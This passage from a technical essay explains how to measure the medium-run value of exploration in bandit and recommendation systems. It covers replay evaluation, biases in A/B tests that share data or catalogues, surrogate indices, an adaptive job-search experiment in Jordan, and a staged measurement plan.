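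This extreme design can show how exploration helps, but not how much it would help in practice. No real group of applicants goes from a low yield to certain success in a year, and a smaller change would be harder to detect. In the main analysis, the company held about 142 interviews a month. At each model's overall share of Black or Hispanic applicants, about 35 of these interviews would go to that group under UCB and 6 under the supervised model. If the group's yield rose from 10% to 15%, a model that judged the group only by the group's own results would need about 200 interviews with its members before the rise was twice the standard error. UCB would reach that number in about six months. The supervised model would take about 34 months, more than twice as long as a 16-month planning period.

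Even then, noticing the change may not affect who is selected, because a group whose yield rises to 15% should not displace applicants with a yield of 30%. In the simulation, however, the group always ends up with a higher yield than everyone else, so finding it is bound to be worthwhile.

### A procedure for other records

A team can avoid several of these problems by recording the right data from the start. For every decision, the system should store the input features, the available options, the probability of choosing each one, the choice made, and the date and value of the outcome. Logging the probabilities means the team doesn't have to estimate them later, a step the hiring study required. The system should also give every option that a future rule might choose some chance of selection. If that chance is never below 5%, no outcome will get a weight above 20 when the team evaluates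 a rule that doesn't randomize its choices.

The team should then replay the exploring rule and a greedy rule in time order, starting both with the same earlier data. Each rule should receive a result only when it would have arrived in real life. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks for this kind of work, based on their experience with push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack. They use replay curves to judge the shape and order of learning, but not its size, because so few records match.

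A single average for the whole period can hide the pattern that matters most in the medium run, which is an early loss followed by a later gain. The team should plot the cumulative difference instead. For decision $s$, let $b_s$ be the logged probability of the option chosen and $r_s$ its reward. Let $E_s$ and $G_s$ be the probabilities that the exploring and greedy rules would have chosen the same option, given what each had learned by then. The estimated difference after $t$ decisions is

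$$D(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{E_s-G_s}{b_s}\,r_s .$$

The lowest point of this curve is the largest loss the organisation would have had to carry, and the point where the curve returns to zero is the estimated break-even date. Decisions on which the rules agree neither change the difference nor add noise to it. Because replay slows learning, the true break-even date may be earlier.

The team should choose its review dates, including the end of its planning horizon, before it sees the curve, and report a range of uncertainty at each date. To calculate the range, it can resample the records within each week, repeat the whole replay several hundred times, and take the middle 95% of the results. Lee and colleagues warn that a carelessly calculated range can make every candidate look significant when none is.

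The ranges would be wide for the checkout page. The table compares showing everyone the challenger with showing everyone the incumbent, assuming 50 customers a day and true conversion rates of 4.5% and 5.0%.

| Review date | True difference in sales | Standard error if 10% of logged customers saw the challenger | Standard error if 50% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | −7.5 | 28 | 17 |
| 90 days | −22.5 | 48 | 29 |
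| 365 days | −91 | 96 | 59 |

Even after a year of records with the 10% share, the true difference is smaller than one standard error. Comparing two learning rules that usually agree would give a smaller standard error, but the difference to detect would also be smaller.

Better estimation methods can reduce some of this noise. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, rely mainly on doubly robust estimation, which predicts every outcome with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either the predictions or the choice probabilities are right. The method helps most when outcomes are predictable. At the checkout, most of the variation is chance, so the method would reduce the one-year standard error with the 10% share only from 96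 to about 94 sales.

Alves and colleagues also caution that such estimates apply to a fixed rule, while a live bandit keeps changing as it learns. They therefore use past records to decide which rules are worth trying, not to predict exactly how those rules will rank in use. A team could reject a rule if its whole range lies below zero at the end of its horizon, after allowing for the learning that replay leaves out. If the range includes both a useful gain and an unacceptable loss, only a live experiment can settle the question.

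## Measure medium-run results in live use

The usual live experiment is an A/B test, which here would apply an exploring rule to half the customers and a greedy rule to the other half. This works for most product changes, but it can give misleading results for exploration. All the losses from trying unfamiliar options fall on the exploring group, while both groups may benefit when those trials improve the data, model or catalogue they share.

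Suppose the checkout page has 10,000 customers left. The exploring rule tests the challenger on 720 of them, the best fixed test size for that horizon. If everyone gets this rule, it gains an expected 8.1 sales. The greedy rule uses the incumbent unless the data raise the challenger's estimate above 5.0%. In an A/B test, each rule gets 5,000 customers, and the exploring group loses an expected 3.6 sales during its 720 trials. Each group then has 4,280 customers left. If the groups share their data, both can switch to the challenger when it does well, and each gains an expected 5.4 sales from its remaining customers.

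| Design | Change in sales, exploring rule | Change in sales, greedy rule | Estimated effect of exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with shared data | +1.8 | +5.4 | −1.4% |
| A/B test with separate data | +1.8 | 0 | +0.7% |
| Same rule for all 10,000 customers | +8.1 | 0 | +1.6% |

The test with shared data makes a useful rule look harmful. Keeping the data separate gives the right sign but still understates the benefit, because fewer customers remain to benefit from the same 720 trials. At this small shop, chance would hide all these effects, since the difference in sales between two groups of 5,000 has a standard deviation of about 22. A platform with enough traffic to measure small effects would be confident in the wrong answer.

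*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows when a test ranks two rules wrongly because they share data. The ranking reverses if the worse rule exploits too much, but stays correct if the worse rule explores too much. For example, when a greedy rule shares data with epsilon-greedy or UCB, the other rule keeps retrying options that the greedy rule has dropped. This prevents lock-in and keeps the greedy rule's expected regret below a constant.

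They also suggest a way to detect the problem. Companies often raise a new rule's share of traffic in steps. If the greedy rule looks better but total performance falls as its share rises, the test has probably ranked the rules wrongly. At the checkout, an even split gains 7.2 sales across both groups. If the greedy rule gets 90% of customers, it takes 7,200 total arrivals for the exploring group to complete its 720 trials, and the total gain falls to about zero. The check can fail if the greedy rule inherits data from an earlier step, because it may keep doing well for some time. Seasonal changes in sales can also look like an effect of the traffic split.

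### Splitting the videos as well as the users

On a recommendation platform, the two groups also share a catalogue, so once exploration has helped a new video find an audience, the greedy rule can recommend it too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to prevent this on one of the largest short-form video platforms. Their figures come from a Google system that is now several years old, but the design remains useful.

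They randomly assigned videos as well as users. Each group's users saw only that group's videos, and they usually put all of a creator's videos in the same group. The shares of users and videos also had to match. If 5% of users explore 5% of the videos, each video gets as much exploratory traffic as it would in a full launch. If those users explored the whole catalogue, the extra views per video would be too few to matter.

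The comparison group used the existing system, which had no explicit exploration. The exploring group's system reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few interactions, and chose ones similar to what each user had watched before. A video lost access to those slots after a set number of positive interactions. Su and colleagues counted only later interactions, so the extra exposure didn't itself count as success.

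| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Increase in the number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The seven-day gap widened during the experiment. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploring group making more videos that attracted an audience. The three-month gains were all close to 50%, so exploration found major hits as well as modest successes.

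These gains came from reserving slots. The team also tested a neural linear bandit, which applies Thompson sampling to the features in the last layer of a neural network. When they split both users and videos, the bandit increased the two seven-day counts by only 5.33% and 5.66%.

Su and colleagues tested the same bandit for six weeks in an ordinary A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. Because the groups shared a catalogue and training data, better learning can't explain much of this difference. Su and colleagues suggest that users discovered new interests and liked seeing newer videos.

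### From a larger catalogue to satisfied users

More successful videos don't necessarily mean that users are more satisfied. People have limited time to watch, so some of the interactions with new videos probably replaced interactions with older ones.

To link the number of discoverable videos to user satisfaction, Su and colleagues ran a four-week experiment in which they randomly removed a share of the videos available to some users. Each of these users lost a different set of videos, which stayed fixed. The system retrieved more candidates at the start to keep the number reaching the ranking stage unchanged. The number of daily users with satisfying interactions, as predicted by a model based on surveys, fell further as the weeks passed. The fall was roughly proportional to the reduction in discoverable videos. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction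 by increasing the number of discoverable videos.

That conclusion is plausible, but removing videos may have a larger effect than adding them. Suppose a user watches the best of ten suitable videos, each with a quality drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1. The best has an expected quality of 0.91. Removing five videos lowers this to 0.83, while adding five raises it only to 0.94. Random removal also takes away established favourites, which exploration doesn't supply. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off. They don't report how much the reserved slots reduced users' engagement, so their results can't show when the gains from exploration made up for that loss.

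Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, report such a loss for a different system on YouTube. They divided roughly ten million recent videos into ten parts and gave each experimental group one part and 6% of users. Exploration increased the number of videos that passed various thresholds of daily impressions, while user engagement fell by only 0.05%. Impressions are a weaker measure than positive interactions, because a system can increase them by showing more videos.

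In another trial, the team measured the loss and the gain from exploring in separate traffic. The system explored new videos in a small share of traffic, then recommended the most promising ones in the rest. With 1% of traffic exploring, engagement fell by 0.16% in that traffic and rose by 0.08% elsewhere. Weighted by traffic, the gain was about 50 times the loss. With 2% exploring and a larger set of videos, engagement fell by 0.19% and rose by 0.15%, and the gain was about 40 times the loss. The team also withheld the system from some users for several weeks, and daily active users were 0.04% higher in the group that had it.

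The comparison platform did not have the new system at all, so some of the gain may come from better matching of videos to users. A greedy version of the same system might also achieve that better matching.

### Separate models and their price

Exploration can also improve the model that recommends content to both groups, which biases the comparison between them. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They studied an experiment that assigned whole countries to a rule that recommended more recently published content. Engagement with this content was also higher in comparison countries where users had similar tastes, probably because data from the treated countries changed the recommendations there. They acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis isn't fully rigorous.

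In their model, the outcome for user $i$ is

$$Y_i=\beta_{z_i}+\delta_{z_i}M+\sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_{z_iz_j},$$

where $z_i$ is the algorithm serving that user, $\beta$ is its basic quality, $M$ is the size of the catalogue and $\delta$ is the value of a larger one. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much user $j$'s data influence user $i$'s recommendations, and $\gamma$ is the value of the data that $j$'s algorithm produces to the one serving $i$.

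If both algorithms benefit equally from any given data, an ordinary A/B test measures none of the difference in how useful their data are. Training two models, each on half the data, measures half of that difference. A test that assigns whole clusters of similar users measures a fraction of it equal to the share of the weights $w_{ij}$ that lies within clusters, so clustering has less bias than separate models if that share is more than half.

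Su and colleagues trained two models in an experiment with 5% of traffic. One learned from users who received exploratory recommendations, and the other from users who didn't. The platform then used each model greedily to serve users. User satisfaction was higher with the model trained on exploratory data, and the gap grew over three months. This comparison measures the value of the data but not any losses from collecting them.

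Separate models also make the test less precise. With 5% of users in each group, the standard error is 3.2 times as large as when the test divides all users evenly. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, so an improvement may come too late for the test to detect. A team should compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out, because a larger group would give its model more data to learn from.

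Assigning whole clusters can be even less precise. Brennan and colleagues roughly estimate that assigning $C$ clusters instead of $N$ individual users multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{N/C}$, which is 100 for a million users in 100 equal clusters. This is the worst case, in which everyone in a cluster behaves identically. If the correlation between users in a cluster is 0.001, the factor in this example is about 3.3.

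### Predicting later results from early ones

Even a well-designed test may take longer than a company wants to wait. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to estimate a long-term effect sooner by combining several early outcomes into a prediction of the later one. The method needs older records that contain both early and late outcomes. If $S$ is the set of early outcomes, $X$ is what was known about each person beforehand and $Y$ is the late outcome, the surrogate index is

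$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\,],$$

estimated from the older records. In a randomized experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same $X$. It must affect the late outcome only through the early ones, a condition called surrogacy. Finally, early and late outcomes must have the same relationship in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues use advertising to show how the estimate can be wrong. Clicks may predict purchases for informative ads, but a clickbait ad can increase clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error.

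They tested the method on a job-training programme in California by hiding the nine-year outcomes for one site and building the index from three others. Employment over the first six quarters closely predicted the programme's average effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of a direct estimate.

Exploration is a harder case because a user's early behaviour may not reflect what the system has learned. Suppose a video service uses an index that predicts the probability that a user will still subscribe in six months as 0.50 plus 0.04 for each hour watched in the first week. Exploration reduces average viewing in that week from 5.0 hours to 4.9, so the index predicts a loss of 0.4 percentage points. But if better recommendations in later months raise the probability by 1 point, the true effect is a gain of 0.6 points. Surrogacy fails because two users with identical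 first weeks can have different later experiences if one service has learned more.

A team could also measure the system itself, for example by counting the videos it has discovered. Su and colleagues' argument takes this approach, using the number of discoverable videos as the early outcome and the removal experiment to link that number to satisfaction. The argument therefore holds only if exploration affects users solely through that number, and if adding videos has the opposite effect to removing them. Even this link would be hard for a typical company to estimate, because it has millions of users but only one catalogue.

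Hidden differences between users can also make the index misleading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that greatly increases engagement among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those likely to cancel, so average engagement rises while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases where unmeasured factors affect both early and late outcomes.

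Evidence from ordinary product tests is more reassuring. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones, and that a metric's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its long-term value. A meta-analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases.

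But the known exceptions include changes to content quality, which, like exploration, give up some immediate engagement. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues also list algorithms that keep learning during a test as an open problem, and conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

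### Early employment in Jordan

An early outcome can misdirect the learning rule as well as the team's evaluation of it. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of job-search assistance in Jordan, run with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation. According to the 2020 working paper, 3,770 people took part in 2019 (1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians). The experiment had a control group and offered three kinds of help: a cash grant worth about \$92, information about interviews and workers' rights, and a planning calendar with reminders.

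The team divided participants into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience. The rule assigned each new participant to one of the four options at random with probability 20%, and otherwise used Thompson sampling with separate estimates for each group. Every option therefore had at least a 5% chance of being assigned. The estimates were based on whether participants reported having a paid job in a phone survey six weeks after assignment.

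At six weeks, none of the three kinds of help had a significant effect on employment. The team estimated that giving each group its best option would raise employment by about 1 percentage point, or 20%. By four months, however, the cash grant had raised Syrians' employment by 3.8 points, or 70%, and their earnings by 65%. The other two kinds of help had raised Syrians' employment at two months, but by four months these effects had weakened and were no longer significant. None of the three improved employment for Jordanians. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) also estimates the value of an improved policy for Syrians at two months, at 8.3 percentage points.

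The rule was therefore adjusting its choices to near-zero differences in six-week employment, before the largest benefit had appeared. Random assignment with a minimum probability of 5% for each option protected the experiment from the consequences. At least 83 of the 1,663 Syrians could be expected to get each option, even if the early results had favoured another. Without that minimum, Thompson sampling could have almost stopped giving out the cash grant before anyone knew that it worked.

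Using a different early outcome might not have solved the problem. The cash grant increased job search among Syrians, but so did the information and the calendar, whose effects on employment didn't last. Among Jordanians, the calendar increased job search without increasing employment. Four-month results would have been more reliable, but the first would have arrived in June, when about 40% of the enrolment period had passed.

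### A measurement plan

The team should predict when the cumulative loss from exploration will be greatest and when exploration will break even, then review the results on those dates and at the end of the useful period. If the exploring group learns only from its own data, only its own customers count towards break-even. At 50 customers a day, a checkout test that needs 1,900 decisions to break even will take 38 days if every customer is in the exploring group, but 380 days if only 10% are.

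The team can keep separate accounts of cost and learning by assigning users at random to three equal groups.

| Group | Rule | Data that train its model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Exploring | The exploring group's |
| Greedy | Greedy | The greedy group's |
| Borrowing | Greedy | The exploring group's |

The team trains neither model on results from the borrowing group. This group uses the same model as the exploring group but doesn't explore, so the difference between their results measures how much exploring worsens results. The difference between the borrowing and greedy groups measures how much the system gains from what it has learned by exploring. If exploration also changes the catalogue, the team should split the catalogue too and let the borrowing group use the exploring group's part.

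Suppose exploration loses 1 sale a week per 1,000 users for eight weeks and 0.2 sales a week after that. What the system learns adds 0.1 sales per 1,000 users in the first week, and this gain rises by 0.1 each week to 0.8, where it stays. The table shows the cumulative effect on sales per 1,000 users over a 26-week horizon.

| Review | Cost | Learning | Net result | Result of an ordinary A/B test |
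|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Week 8 | 8.0 | 3.6 | −4.4 | −8.0 |
| Week 16 | 9.6 | 10.0 | +0.4 | −9.6 |
| Week 26 | 11.6 | 18.0 | +6.4 | −11.6 |

Exploration makes up for its losses in week 16. The ordinary test shows a loss at every review because its greedy group also benefits from everything the system learns, so the comparison captures only the losses from exploring.

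When the main exploration ends at week 8, the team should also freeze a copy of the exploring group's model and use it greedily for another random group of users. Comparing this copy with the borrowing group's model, which is still being updated, shows how quickly what the model learned earlier goes out of date. If the frozen copy does just as well at week 16, the smaller amount of exploration since week 8 has added nothing. If it does worse, the gap is probably an upper limit on what that exploration added, because ordinary results would have kept some of the model's knowledge current anyway. Further exploration is worthwhile only if it adds more than the 0.2 sales a week it loses.

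The plan also needs a stopping rule. Exploration should stop immediately if its cost exceeds the agreed budget. At each review, it should also stop if the likely benefit of more exploration before the end date is less than its cost. Past losses, such as the deficit of 4.4 sales at week 8, shouldn't affect this second decision, because neither stopping nor continuing will recover them. They still count when judging whether the whole programme was worthwhile. The team also needs to allow for repeated checks, because four equally spaced reviews, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

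This plan needs a lot of traffic. At a base conversion rate of 5%, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.8 sales per 1,000 users in a one-week comparison requires about 1.2 million users per group. The shop with 50 customers a day could not run it. That shop should use the break-even calculation to decide whether to explore, record what each trial cost and what it learned, and ignore small differences in total sales, which will be mostly noise.
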